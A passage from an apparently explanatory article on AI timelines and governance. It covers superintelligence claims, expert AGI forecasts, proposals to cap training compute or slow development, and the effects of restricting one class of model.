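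Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote the same month that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. His post followed an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified that proof. Claude had produced a smaller result that others did check, raising a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. That result is impressive, but a computer can confirm answers in mathematics, so it is weak evidence about fields where that isn't possible.

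A September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others is more cautious. Its tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be a large step towards automated research, but still some way short of superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 and got a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasters with strong track records gave 2047. Part of the gap comes from the definition of AGI, which requires AI to outdo nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also found that its experts tended to underestimate recent progress, and they answered before METR's assessment. But they may be right that the last few occupations will take far longer than the first,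 as one would expect from the distinction between narrow and broad abilities.

Anthropic considers a similar range of outcomes in three scenarios, which The Decoder summarises as a stall, continued gains under human direction, and full self-improvement. In the second, a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Such a company could stay commercial for many years without AI taking over its research.

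### Declining the last stage

All these forecasts assume that companies will keep moving towards superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejects that assumption in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and great intelligence, and that companies can build very valuable tools without all three. He wants governments to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence until people know how to control them, partly by capping any training run at 10²⁷ operations.

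Under Aguirre's plan, the commercial stage would continue without a superintelligence stage after it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI argues for stopping because the industry is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely". OpenAI has come close to agreeing about the problem. It wrote in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement, but it kept its 2028 target.

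A fixed cap on computing has two weaknesses. By Berg and Ho's figures, the largest known training run in mid-2025 used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. At the usual growth of four to five times a year, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ by mid-2026, so enforcing the cap now would mean withdrawing models or freezing their size. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained at the limit two years from now would match one trained today with nine times as much computing, and automated research would shorten that time.

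In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for AI development to slow down rather than stop. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. During the same weeks, METR was measuring Anthropic's doubled pace. Amodei may still be sincere, because a company that slows down alone mostly changes which company leads. Anthropic had made that argument in June, when it called for a pause that several companies and countries could verify.

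Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would increase that danger. Lorica raises the more practical difficulty that regulators would have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. It makes up a quarter of the work on Anthropic's index, but on OpenAI's measure it could include every task an agent is involved in.

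Slowing work on one kind of model can shift computing to others, as happened at OpenAI. In August it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because of its hacking ability. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class work fell by 59% in the training runs OpenAI analysed, but researchers reassigned chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that held back one kind of model would also need to cover the chips this freed up, and only a government could enforce that across competing companies.
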